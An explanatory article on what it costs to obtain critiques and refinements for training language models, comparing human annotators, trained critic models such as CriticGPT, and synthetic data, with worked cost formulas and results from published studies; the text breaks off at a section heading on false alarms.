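# The costs of human critiques, learned critic models and synthetic refinement data for language models

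## What critiques and refinements are, and what there is to pay for

A large language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and it writes by predicting one token after another. Developers then train it further to answer questions, summarise documents or write code in the way people want. One way to improve its answers is to point out in ordinary language what is wrong with them and have a model write a better version. The comments can come from people, from a model trained to criticise, or from ordinary models that generate the whole exchange as training data. Each source involves different expenses, and the one with the cheapest comments can still lead to the most expensive project.

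### Answers, critiques and refinements

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) defined the basic tasks by their inputs and outputs. Given a question, a model writes an answer. Given the question and the answer, a model writes a critique, which states a flaw in the answer. A refinement is a new answer meant to improve on the old one. In conditional refinement, the model sees the question, the old answer and a critique, while in direct refinement it doesn't see a critique.

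In their example, the model is asked to summarise the setting of a short story about a quiet king who never gives orders and does all the work himself. The model describes a medieval kingdom, but the end of the story reveals that the king is "Minecraft Steve", so the critique says, "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." The conditional refinement keeps almost all of the first answer and adds that the kingdom is in the video game Minecraft. With direct refinement, the model would have had to notice the omission without a critique.

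Saunders and colleagues also collected yes-or-no judgements of whether an answer has any flaw worth criticising and whether a given critique is valid and helpful. Somebody has to supply both kinds of label, and both make it possible to discard bad critiques.

The model whose answers are criticised is the answering model (papers often call it the actor or the policy). When it criticises and rewrites its own work, this is called self-refinement. Direct refinement, which uses no critique, is the natural control for any claim that critiques help. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that conditional refinement, which uses a critique, narrowly beat direct refinement, and only when they sampled several critiques and kept the one with the highest predicted helpfulness. Producing eight direct refinements and picking the best seemed to be a better use of computing, and small models gained little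 or nothing from either kind of refinement. The measurements were noisy and the models are now old, but it is still fair to test whether critiques improve answers more than the same amount of computing used without them.

### How a model learns from this material

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to train a model on refinements or critiques. Developers show the model prompts together with good outputs, and training makes those outputs more probable. The outputs can be refinements if the aim is better answers, or critiques if the aim is a model that criticises.

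A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt with a label marking which is better. An original answer and its refinement form such a pair if the refinement is better. Some methods train on the pairs directly. In *Human or Synthetic?*, for example, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned their models on the preferred answers and then applied direct preference optimisation. This method raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model.

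Other methods use the pairs to train a reward model, a language model modified to output a single score. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard form, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The probability that one option is preferred over the other depends only on the difference between their scores. It is one half when the scores are equal, and about 73 percent for an option that leads by one point. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the recorded labels as well as possible.

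In reinforcement learning, the model generates outputs and learns from their scores. Each complete output is called a rollout, and its score is called the reward. The reward comes from a reward model or a verifier, which is an automatic check such as running unit tests (small programs that test other code) or comparing the output with a known final answer. The algorithm makes a rollout's tokens more probable if the reward was higher than expected and less probable if it was lower, so it needs an estimate of the expected reward.

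### Two meanings of "critic"

In reinforcement learning, "critic" has long meant a component that reads a partial answer and predicts the reward the finished answer will receive on average. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, write this prediction as V(s) = E[R | s], where s is the prompt plus the text so far and R is the final reward. The critic outputs a number for every token. Users never see these numbers, and developers discard the critic once training ends.

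A value-predicting critic is also optional. Group-based methods, the best known of which is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), sample several rollouts for one prompt, subtract the group's average reward from each reward, and divide the result by the group's standard deviation. If four rollouts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the two successes count as +1 and the two failures as −1. These methods require more sampling. In the experiments of Qi and colleagues, the group-based method drew 16 responses per prompt, compared with one for the method with a value-predicting critic.

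From here on, "critic model" means a language model trained to write critiques. Both this meaning and the older one can be relevant in a single paper. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to comment on computer code. They found that value-predicting networks, which are critics in the older sense, gave noisy estimates of how good a critique was, and switched to GRPO, which doesn't use such a network.

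Some recent designs have features of both. The "generative critic" in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reasons in text before giving its estimate, but the estimate is still a number, so it is a value predictor. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) uses the older vocabulary for a model whose feedback on actions is text, so that model counts as a critic model here. The distinction matters for the budget because a value predictor needs computing only during training, while a critic model may have to run for as long as the product is in use.

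### What critiques are for

Critiques can improve a model's answers while it is in use. The critic of Xie and colleagues analyses a program's strengths and weaknesses, suggests changes and then judges whether the program is correct. The answering model revises the program, and the cycle can repeat until the critic judges it correct. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents, which are models that work through a task step by step with tools. The agent decides when to ask for advice, up to three times per task in the main tests. Each request requires generating another critique and gives the answering model more text to read.

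Critiques can also be used to train the answering model. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) compares critiques of increasing detail, from a statement that the solution is wrong, to that statement plus the correct answer, to a step-by-step evaluation. A fixed rule with access to the correct answer can produce the first two at almost no cost, but a step-by-step evaluation needs a model. The choice of critic also matters. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (Singh, Sredharan and colleagues, 2026) reported accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, of 36.6 percent after ordinary reinforcement learning, 39.6 percent when a fixed model supplied feedback during training, and 46.6 percent when the critic model was trained together with the answering model.

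The last use of critiques is to help human raters. Saunders and colleagues asked people to find flaws in summaries, some of which other people had written to mislead. Raters who saw eight model-written critiques found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for raters who worked alone, and both groups took about the same time. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) notes that people need only about ten minutes to evaluate such a summary, so the experiment does not test tasks that are really hard to judge. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, studied a harder task, in which contractors reviewed code starting from a critic model's draft comments. In this arrangement, the end user never sees the critique, and the developer pays for it once per rated answer to get a more reliable label.

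### Where critiques come from, and what each source needs

When people write the critiques and refinements, the main expense is skilled time, which the next section prices. Saunders and colleagues had their labellers write questions, answers, critiques and refinements, and also make yes-or-no judgements. The work ran in rounds because the labellers criticised outputs from models trained on the earlier rounds. This approach needs modest computing and no verifier. The strongest reason to hire people is that much of what users ask for can't be checked automatically.

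Developers who train a critic model can replace some human labour with verifiers and computing. McAleese and colleagues relied mostly on labour. Contractors inserted bugs into model-written code, described each bug, and then rated several critiques of the altered code. The team trained a reward model on those ratings and used it to train the critic. In use, their system also searched over 28 samples for each input, a computing cost that the price of the training data does not include.

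Xie and colleagues used no human ratings. They rewarded a critique when the revised program passed its unit tests, which required 18,820 programming problems with tests attached and a secure environment to run the code. Polezhaev and colleagues rewarded a critique when the agent then completed its task. For each sampled point in a task, they generated 16 critiques and ran the agent to the end from each one, on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 processors. For tasks such as dialogue, which have no equivalent of unit tests, *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) proposes rewarding a critique according to whether the refined answer is preferable to the original. This method doesn't require anyone to rate the critiques, but it still requires a way to compare the answers.

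For **fully synthetic data**, models write the answers, critiques and rewrites, and a filter selects what to keep. People still choose the prompts and filters, and in Constitutional AI, an early large-scale method of this type, they also write the principles a model uses to criticise and revise answers. Computing costs come from generation and checking, and checking can be the larger share. Banerjee and colleagues had a judge model (a language model that compares outputs) vote 32 times on every pair of answers, and judging took more than 98 percent of what they spent on synthetic data. Their data contained no critiques, but any pipeline that relies on repeated judging will have the same kind of expense. Where a verifier exists, it can replace the judge.

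Without a verifier, the judge's errors pass into the data. Manning's *Synthetic Data*, a textbook chapter, gives the rule of thumb that human data is noisy with little bias, while synthetic preference data has less noise and more bias. Noise averages out as a dataset grows but bias does not, so adding more synthetic data does not correct the judge's bias. This may partly explain why synthetic data has replaced human data more in some uses than in others. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, model-written answers have largely replaced human ones for supervised fine-tuning, while the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

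### The cost formula

One formula covers all of these arrangements:

Total cost = set-up cost + (number of usable examples × unit cost) + (number of queries served × extra inference cost per query)

Unit cost = cost of one attempt ÷ acceptance rate

Set-up cost includes everything a project pays for once: verifiers, training runs, and instructions for labellers. It also includes the rollouts used to train a critic model, because they produce a better model rather than a stock of examples. The last term, inference, is the cost of running a finished model, and it counts only what the critiques add to the usual cost of answering. If a critic model assists human raters, its running cost is part of the cost of one attempt.

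Dividing by the acceptance rate accounts for rejected attempts. If one attempt in five survives filtering, a developer has to pay for generating and checking five attempts, on average, for each usable example. Banerjee and colleagues calculated the price of their synthetic pairs this way, dividing total spending by the number of pairs that survived. Their estimate for human data covers the annotators' labour, and neither figure includes set-up. Published unit costs often have this narrow scope, which is reasonable for comparing datasets but misleading for forecasting what a project will cost.

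The following numbers are invented. Project A pays people to write critiques and refinements and trains the answering model on them. The model then works alone. Project B uses models to generate its examples, trains a critic model on them, and runs that critic on every query.

| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up cost | $5,000 | $30,000 |
| Cost of one attempt | $18 | $0.02 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 20% |
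| Unit cost | $20 | $0.10 |
| Usable examples | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Cost of all examples | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Queries served | 10 million | 10 million |
| Extra inference cost per query | $0 | $0.004 |
| Cost of extra inference | $0 | $40,000 |
| **Total** | **$45,000** | **$80,000** |

Project B's examples are 200 times cheaper, but the project costs nearly twice as much. Half of its total is the cost of running the critic, at less than half a cent per query. Project B would be the cheaper of the two if it served fewer than 1.25 million queries. Its total also depends on the filter. At an acceptance rate of 5 percent, the unit cost would rise to only $0.40, but the total would rise to $110,000. If the team instead trained the answering model directly on the generated examples and served it without a critic, there would be no running cost for the critic and the total would be at most $40,000.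 Whether a project has further costs after training therefore depends on how it uses the critiques, while their source determines the price of the examples.

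## What it costs to have people write critiques

Annotators, the people who write or label the data, spend only part of their paid time on critiques that end up in the training data. They first have to learn the task, several of them may critique the same answer, and some critiques fail quality checks. A person or a model then has to use each critique to write a better answer.

### Recruiting and training annotators

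The cost of recruitment depends on how much the annotators need to know. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) needed critiques of short summaries of Reddit posts for *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*. They hired experienced annotators through the data-labelling company Surge AI and chose 31 of them after reviewing their trial work. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) needed a wider range of critiques for *HelpSteer3*, which covers general subjects, science, programming and 13 languages besides English. They recruited more than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries through two companies. For science and programming, they accepted only people with relevant qualifications, such as a degree in the field or experience as a software engineer.

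Sometimes the skill is so specialised that the project has to teach it. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to correct detailed captions that a model had drafted for short video clips. Untrained workers lacked the vocabulary. Some used "bird's-eye view", which means a view from straight above, for any view from high up, and one described an ordinary building as a "circular tower" because a fisheye lens had bent its outline.

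More than 600 people applied to the project. Candidates studied the guidelines, took several rounds of exams and then practised labelling camera movements and other visual features. New annotators typically needed one and a half to three months of paid training to reach 90 percent accuracy. About 20 people went on to write captions, and about 8 of those became reviewers. According to Cen and colleagues, this training cost more than any other part of the project, including the annotation, and was the main reason they stopped at about 4,000 videos.

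The finished work was cheap by comparison. Captioners earned a base rate of $30 for each set of ten videos, with five captions per video. That is $0.60 per caption, including the critique. Reviewers earned at least $15 for checking each set. At these rates, 4,000 videos would cost $12,000 to caption and at least $6,000 to review.

Training could cost more than that. Captioners spent about 15 minutes on each video, so the base rate works out at $12 an hour. Suppose each of the 20 captioners had trained for 200 hours at that wage (the number of hours is invented). Training would have cost $2,400 per person. The project produced about 20,000 examples, or 1,000 per captioner, so training would have added $2.40 to a critique that cost $0.60 to write. If the same people had written 10,000 critiques each, it would have added only $0.24. Because training is a set-up cost, it adds most to the cost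 of each critique in small projects that need rare skills.

### Guidelines and writing

Saunders and colleagues hired contractors fluent in English, paid them by the hour and sent them instructions through Slack. The work ran in three rounds, each with its own web interface. In the first, contractors read a passage, wrote one to eight questions about it and answered them.

In the second round, labellers rated, ranked and criticised several model-written answers to each question. The guidelines called for specific critiques that made one point each, and ruled out remarks such as "This answer could be better". Labellers listed the critiques roughly in order of importance and marked each as minor, medium, major or critical, with each grade meant to be about twice as severe as the one below it. They also wrote a refinement for each critique, each improving on the previous one. If an answer was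 too poor to repair, they marked it for a complete rewrite.

In the third round, labellers judged between 8 and 16 model-written critiques per answer and could add a better one of their own. The resulting training set for topic-based summarisation (summaries of one aspect of a text) contained:

| Type of example | Number |
|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 6,235 |
| Judgements of whether an answer has a flaw | 31,279 |
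| Critiques | 15,277 |
| Refinements | 14,323 |
| Judgements of whether a critique is helpful | 41,724 |

Some of these labels cost nothing extra. An answer that a labeller did not critique counted as flawless, and so did the last refinement in a series. Other work was of little use. Labellers ranked the helpful critiques, but the team never used the rankings. Labellers also wrote 19,194 critiques for earlier tasks before the project switched to topic-based summarisation. Those critiques stayed in the training set, although the published results concern only the later task. Most research projects change course like this, and the abandoned work adds to the total labour bill even if the unit cost leaves it out.

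Wang and colleagues used a simpler format. An annotator wrote 2 to 10 sentences, or 50 to 250 words, starting with a fixed phrase that graded the answer on a five-step scale from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". Annotators could look up facts online but could not use language models. They also saw two answers to the same prompt before finalising their comments, which discouraged them from being too harsh about minor faults.

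It matters whether the guidelines ask annotators to correct errors as well as point them out. Cen and colleagues used a model to damage their annotators' critiques in different ways, trained a captioning model on each version, and tested whether it could tell a corrected caption from the faulty draft. The model trained on the original critiques was right 89.8 percent of the time. When the critiques named an error but not its correction ("the man is not wearing white" instead of "the man is wearing black, not white"), accuracy fell to 67.2 percent. It fell to 56.6 percent when the critiques omitted errors and to 47.1 percent when they contained false corrections, which is no better than guessing. Leaving out corrections may save annotators a little writing time, but the loss in accuracy could outweigh that saving.

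### Repeat annotation and filtering

Most projects pay for some critiques or labels more than once because one person's judgement is unreliable. Saunders and colleagues generally gave 5 percent of tasks to ten labellers each to measure how well they agreed. If all ten do the whole task, 100 tasks require 145 pieces of work (95 for the tasks done once and 50 for the five tasks done ten times).

Wang and colleagues had three to five annotators criticise every answer, then kept the three critiques whose grades agreed most closely. They had found that an outlier, such as one grade of "slightly helpful" against four of "perfectly helpful", was usually a mistake. They kept three critiques instead of one because people who agree on a grade may notice different faults. If even the closest three disagreed widely, they dropped the answer.

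The final dataset has critiques of 81,642 answers, or about 245,000 critiques at three per answer. When five people critiqued an answer, at most 60 percent of their critiques were accepted, so each accepted critique cost at least two thirds more than the price of writing one.

Cen and colleagues instead had a second person check every critique and caption and fix any errors. A model trained on the unreviewed critiques picked the better caption 73.1 percent of the time, compared with 89.8 percent when trained on the reviewed ones. The model's own captions also improved, from 14.8 to 18.2 on BLEU-4, a measure of how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference. The reference captions had gone through the same review, which may make the reviewed data look better than it is. Even so, the gain in accuracy was large, and review cost as little as half the captioners' base pay.

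### Why some editors ignored the critiques

HelpSteer3 has critiques of 81,642 answers, but only 14,461 of those answers, or 18 percent, have a human-written refinement in the final data. This is partly because Wang and colleagues did not send out answers for editing if most annotators had found them perfectly helpful or not helpful. The first group needed no improvement, and the second would have had to be rewritten from scratch.

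For the remaining answers, a separate pool of annotators received the critiques and edited the answers accordingly. Early in the project, many editors ignored the critiques and changed whatever they thought needed changing. In one example, the answer was a list of facts about destination weddings, and the critique was that the item on "unique experiences" was too generic to include. A good edit removed only that item, while a bad one also deleted an item on the local economy and added remarks about vendor prices and marriage law.

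When the researchers inspected these disagreements, they found that the critiques were right much more often than the editors. They blamed the incentives. An annotator who points out a serious fault doesn't have to repair it, but an editor who agrees that it is serious has more work to do. The temptation to dismiss a fault would be greatest under a fixed fee per task, because every extra repair lowers the editor's hourly earnings. Bad edits shortened an answer by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened it by 33, which fits this explanation because deleting text is easier than writing it.

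Wang and colleagues had some of these tasks done again. They also asked each editor to summarise the changes, used a language model to check which critiques the summary addressed, and left the rest out of the training example. An average of 2.3 critiques per edited answer remained. The team still used some of the failed edits, pairing them with good edits to train a reward model. A project that separates criticism from repair should budget for checking that the repair follows the criticism.

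Cen and colleagues arranged the work so that this problem hardly arose. The annotator wrote a critique, a model rewrote the caption, and the annotator revised the critique until the caption was right. A vague or incomplete critique therefore made more work for the person who wrote it. Pay also encouraged careful work. Captioners lost part of their fee if a reviewer found many errors, and reviewers earned up to $35 per set instead of $15 when there was more to correct. Random checks by managers discouraged reviewers from inventing errors. One round of criticism and rewriting was enough in 95 percent of cases.

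### Leaving the rewriting to a model

If a model does the rewriting, people only have to write the critiques. Scheurer and colleagues developed this idea into a training method called imitation learning from language feedback:

1. The answering model writes an answer to a prompt.
2. A person writes a critique of the answer.
3. A refining model reads the prompt, the answer and the critique, and generates several refinements.
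4. An automatic check selects the best refinement.
5. The developers fine-tune the answering model to produce that refinement from the prompt alone.

After the last step, the answering model no longer needs the critique. The developers can then collect critiques of its new answers and repeat the process.

For summaries, the refining model generated five refinements of each answer. To choose among them, the researchers asked a language model whether each refinement incorporated the critique, and calculated a score from the probabilities it assigned to the two possible replies:

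score = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))

They averaged this score over five wordings of the question and kept the refinement with the highest average. The justification starts from an ideal model that would produce each answer with a probability proportional to e^(β × score), where β sets how strongly it favours high scores. Nobody can sample from this model directly, so the method samples refinements, treats them as equally likely, and weights them by their scores. If β is very large, the best refinement receives all the weight, and training reduces to ordinary fine-tuning on that one text.

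Scheurer and colleagues collected 5,000 training examples and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on them. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model's summaries to human-written ones 31.3 percent of the time. The rate was 28.9 percent after fine-tuning on human-written summaries and 27.3 percent after fine-tuning on the original, uncorrected summaries. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the lead over fine-tuning on human-written summaries could easily be due to chance.

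They also tested how much the critiques improved the refinements. Refinements written without a critique beat the original summary 59.4 percent of the time, and those written with one beat it 63.9 percent of the time. Picking the best of five refinements raised this to 69.1 percent, though the selection also relied on the critique. As in the work of Saunders and colleagues, direct refinement achieved a good part of the gain without any human comment.

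Critiques did not save much labour here either. Writing one took 182.5 seconds on average, while writing an ideal summary took 195.5 and choosing the better of two summaries took 61.5. (These averages exclude tasks that took over seven minutes.) The researchers trained a reward model on the comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 summaries from an existing model. This beat every fine-tuned model, though it required generating 64 summaries for each request. Combining this selection method with fine-tuning brought the win rate against human-written summaries to 50.8 percent, which means the two were roughly equal in quality.

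The dataset and the human evaluations cost $40,000 in total, or $8 per training example. The $8 covers more than a critique, because the total also includes the comparisons, the ideal summaries and the tests.

Programming suits the method better because repairing a program can take much longer than explaining what is wrong with it, and unit tests can select the refinements. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback*, gave a small open model 30 attempts at each of 974 basic Python problems. Every attempt failed on 321 of them. For each, they asked an annotator to choose a failed program that looked easy to fix, write a critique and make the smallest repair that passed the tests. Annotators took 27 minutes per problem on average and were paid $23 for each. The researchers kept an example only if the critique was correct, the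 repaired program passed and the repair was small, which left 195. If they paid for all 321, each usable example cost about $38.

At first, only 2 percent of the refinements the model wrote from critiques passed the tests. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a copy of the model on 44 of the human-written critiques and repairs, which raised the rate to 19 percent. They gave this refining model critiques for 128 more problems, and in 30 attempts per problem it produced a working program for 78 of them. They then fine-tuned the original model on those 78 programs. On 100 test problems, the share it solved at the first attempt rose from 26 to 36 percent.

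Ten points is a large gain for so little data. Chen and colleagues count 122 critiques used (the 44 and the 78), but people had to write 172, because 50 led to no working program. Fine-tuning on the human repairs gave 33 percent, three points less than the model's repairs did, but that difference is too small on 100 problems to show that the model's repairs were better. They were at least about as good, so a developer could stop paying for human repairs once there are enough to train the refining model.

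Replacing the human critiques worked less well. When an OpenAI model from 2022 wrote both the critiques and the refinements, the result after training was 19 or 25 percent, depending on the prompt, which is worse than with no training. Its critiques were about a third as long as the human ones, and in 14 percent of a sample of 50, it wrote that nothing needed fixing. Results from a model that old are weak evidence of what current models can do.

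Small numbers of human critiques do not always work so well. In an earlier study, Scheurer and several of the same colleagues had improved on an existing summarisation model with only 100 critiques of their own. With 100 critiques from hired annotators, the method did worse than that model. The researchers' critiques had often spelled out what the new summary should contain, while the annotators' were more varied. Results from critiques written by researchers may therefore be hard to reproduce with hired annotators, and budgets rarely include the researchers' time.

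### From minutes to dollars

The labour price of a critique is the time it takes multiplied by the hourly rate. In the experiments of McAleese and colleagues, contractors took a median of about 50 minutes to criticise a piece of model-written code. At an illustrative $40 an hour, one such critique costs about $33, and at $100 an hour it costs $83. The same calculation for the other projects gives much lower prices:

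| Work | Time | At $40 an hour | At $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critique of a short summary (Scheurer and colleagues) | 3 minutes | $2 | $5 |
| Critique of one video caption (Cen and colleagues) | 3 minutes | $2 | $5 |
| Critique and repair of a short program (Chen and colleagues) | 27 minutes | $18 | $45 |
| Critique of code from real users' requests (McAleese and colleagues) | 50 minutes | $33 | $83 |

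The times are measured, but the two hourly rates are only examples. The last time is a median and the others are averages. Budgeting requires the average, which is often higher than the median for tasks like these because a few take very long. The $33 figure may therefore be too low even if the hourly rate is right.

Advertised pay varies widely. On December 4, 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate, gathered from the platforms that recruit people for this work. For software and IT roles, the median advertised rate was $30 an hour on the lowest-paying of 18 platforms and $110 on the highest-paying. At those rates, a 50-minute critique costs $25 or $92. Specialists in other fields can cost more: platform medians ran from $37 to $180 in medicine and nursing, and from $18 to $180 in finance and accounting. Some of the spread is due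 to platforms hiring in different countries, but even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically advertised more than four times the rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work.

None of these figures represents typical pay. AITraining.jobs counts listings, so a role with a few hours of work can count as much as one that employs hundreds of people, and an advertised rate doesn't show what people earn once they start. The two research projects give some idea of actual pay, but they are too few to establish a normal wage, and they differ in skill and date. Annotators in Chen and colleagues' 2023 study earned $23 for 27 minutes, or about $51 an hour. The video captioners' base rate in 2026 was $12 an hour, which equals the lowest platform median for English-language work; the highest is $160. A developer who hires through a labelling company also pays that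 company's margin, which neither wages nor job listings include.

The number of critiques per answer can affect the budget as much as the wage does. If five contractors each criticise the same piece of code for 50 minutes, as the most thorough version of the HelpSteer3 procedure would require, and earn $40 an hour, the critiques cost $167 in total. If three of the five are kept, each usable critique costs $56, not counting the cost of training the contractors or repairing the code.

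## Critic models trained on human ratings

If a contractor takes 50 minutes to criticise a piece of code, a developer can afford human critiques of only a small share of a model's answers. It may be cheaper to have a model write the critiques and pay people to rate them. A critic trained on those ratings can then write more critiques for only the cost of computing. OpenAI used this method to train CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues described in 2024.

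### Why rating can be cheaper than writing

Checking a fault that someone has pointed out usually takes less work than finding it. One of Saunders and colleagues' test tasks was a logic puzzle in which every condition on a list has to hold. A critique of a proposed solution names one condition that fails. Anyone can check that condition in seconds, but finding it may mean going through the whole list. Each rating session also produces a lot of data, because a rater who ranks four critiques of the same program provides six preference pairs for the reward model.

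The time saved by rating critiques instead of writing them depends on whether the rater can tell that a critique is right. For example, one critique of a program might claim that a library function fails on empty input, while another complains about unclear variable names. The first is far more useful if it is true, but a rater who doesn't know the library has to test the function to find out. If the program also has a serious bug that neither critique mentions, the rater will notice it only by reviewing the code from scratch, which takes about as long as writing a critique.

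McAleese and colleagues found that when two contractors compared the same pair of critiques of ordinary low-rated code, they often disagreed about which was better. Contractors agreed more often when they had a description of a known bug. Of all the questions about a critique, they agreed most on whether it mentioned that bug.

### Inserting the bugs

To give raters a known fault, McAleese and colleagues first had contractors insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if reporting it in a code review. In one example, the user wanted a function that makes a number of separate lists. The contractor changed one line so that the function returned the same list many times over, so editing one list would change all of them.

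Obvious bugs would have taught the critic little, so contractors ran an existing critic on the altered program and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. If it found the bug all three times, they tried a subtler one. The team did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder for both critics and researchers to find. The team gave contractors a newer critic to test against twice during the project.

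The contractor who had inserted the bug then compared four critiques of the altered program, three written by models and one the contractor's own description. The contractor scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned the inserted bug, whether it missed other severe problems, whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem, how concise it was, and how good it was compared with the others. Contractors also explained their scores in writing, and a more experienced colleague checked a sample of each contractor's tasks (median 14 percent). Contractors tended to score their own descriptions higher than independent raters did.

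The total and average text lengths that McAleese and colleagues report for the training set imply about 7,300 altered programs with 22,000 model-written critiques, and 5,700 unaltered programs with 23,000. They do not say how long the rating took. If, for illustration, a contractor earning $40 an hour took one hour to insert a bug, describe it and rate the critiques, the altered programs would cost $292,000. That is about $13 per rated critique, compared with $33 for a person to write one in 50 minutes at the same wage. The actual collection ran for several months and covered many versions and sizes of the critic.

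Training critics only on ratings of unaltered code would save the labour of inserting bugs, but critics trained this way performed much worse on both inserted and naturally occurring bugs. GPT-4 replaced the human raters in this comparison. McAleese and colleagues suspect that ratings without a known bug were too inconsistent to produce a good reward model.

As a next step, McAleese and colleagues suggested having a model insert the bugs instead, partly because its bugs might look more like the mistakes models really make. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to insert bugs, although the purpose was to test programs that repair bugs, not to train critics. The model writes out each change with the added and removed lines marked, and its training examples exclude edits that change the text too little or too much. *EnGRICH*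 (2026) saves labour in a different way. It trains a judge model that writes a critique before choosing between two answers, but only a small part of its training data includes human critiques. The rest has only a label for the better answer. The method learns from the human critiques what to look for, then uses those points to supervise training on the larger set.

### Training the critic and searching for a good critique

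The reward model learned to predict the contractors' overall rankings. Its training data included all the critique comparisons, plus as many ordinary ChatGPT comparisons as the computing budget allowed. The team then used the predicted ratings as the reward to train the critic with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The resulting critic was accurate but wrote short critiques that left things out. To make them more thorough, McAleese and colleagues added a search that runs every time the critic is in use. Each critique consists of quoted passages from the answer, called highlights, with a comment on each. The search forces the critic to start a highlight and generates four versions of what follows. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, forces each to add another highlight, and again generates four continuations of each. After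 four rounds, there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 critiques to choose from. The winner is the one with the highest value of

reward model score + (length modifier × number of highlights)

The length modifier is the amount each highlight adds to a critique's total score. Suppose one critique has two highlights and a reward score of 1.0, and another has four highlights and a reward score of 0.7. With a modifier of 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 1.1, so the shorter critique scores higher. With a modifier of 0.2, they are 1.4 and 1.5, so the longer one does. A developer can therefore make the critic more thorough without retraining it, but it will also raise more false alarms. The standard setting produced four highlights on average.

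### How well CriticGPT did

McAleese and colleagues tested the critic on inserted bugs it had not seen in training and on naturally occurring ones. The natural bugs came from ChatGPT answers that a human rater had already marked down for a clear fault. They are more realistic than the inserted bugs but also easier and less severe, since somebody had managed to find each of them. Contractors then compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them:

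| Comparison | Bugs | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against unassisted contractors | Inserted | Over 80% |
| CriticGPT against unassisted contractors | Natural | 62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | Natural | 62.7% |
| Contractors using CriticGPT against unassisted contractors | Natural | 60.4% |

The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, and they could run the code and look things up. They did worse than the models mainly because they made fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know particular libraries or because the bugs were very hard to find. McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely have beaten the models, but these contractors were the people OpenAI was paying to rate ChatGPT's answers.

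The critic also helped recheck old labels. The team ran it, without the search, on many ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the reviewer agreed there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Second raters who saw "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly poor ratings only 6 percent of the time.

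The 24 percent figure covers only the answers the critic had complained about, so it doesn't show how many of all the answers rated flawless were bad. Some reviewers may also have lowered their rating because they deferred to the critique. Still, a reviewer who rechecks 100 flagged answers will lower about 24 ratings, compared with about 6 for 100 answers without critiques. For a developer who already owns a large set of human ratings, rechecking them this way may be the cheapest use of a critic.

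All these tests used short pieces of code, averaging about 400 tokens. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". They built a later OpenAI reviewer that can search a whole code repository and run programs, which helped it catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms. General-purpose models with similar access have also improved quickly. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested them on 1,000 code changes with bugs that people had later confirmed. The best reviewer identified the bug in its top five comments 71.9 percent of the time, up from 47.7 percent for a model released five months earlier. It did much worse on a large company's private code, where more of the bugs could be recognised only by knowing the rest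 of the project.

### The estimate of 30 times the computing

A developer could also get a better critic by using a larger model. To compare the two approaches, McAleese and colleagues applied their training to models of several sizes and measured how often each missed an inserted bug. The smallest used about one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, the computing spent on next-token prediction before any fine-tuning. Larger models missed fewer bugs, and at a given size, the trained critics missed substantially fewer than ChatGPT. Extrapolating ChatGPT's trend beyond the largest model, the team estimated that it would need about 30 times the pretraining compute to match the miss rate of the full-sized CriticGPT without search.

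If the estimate is right, a few hundred thousand dollars of labour could replace an enormous increase in the cost of pretraining, at least for finding inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues call their extrapolation naive, and it relies on the trend continuing well beyond any model they tested. It is also based on the kind of bug the critic had trained on. On naturally occurring bugs, CriticGPT without search could be less thorough than ChatGPT, because it had learned to leave out types of error that were rare among the inserted ones. The figure of 30 therefore can't be a general exchange rate between ratings and computing. Pretraining a larger model would also improve its performance on many tasks besides critique, whereas the ratings only improved the critic.

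ChatGPT had its own advantage in these tests because OpenAI had fine-tuned it with much more data and computing power than CriticGPT. McAleese and colleagues therefore trained another version of ChatGPT on a budget closer to CriticGPT's. CriticGPT found more of the natural bugs than this version and made fewer false claims, even without the search.

### What false alarms cost

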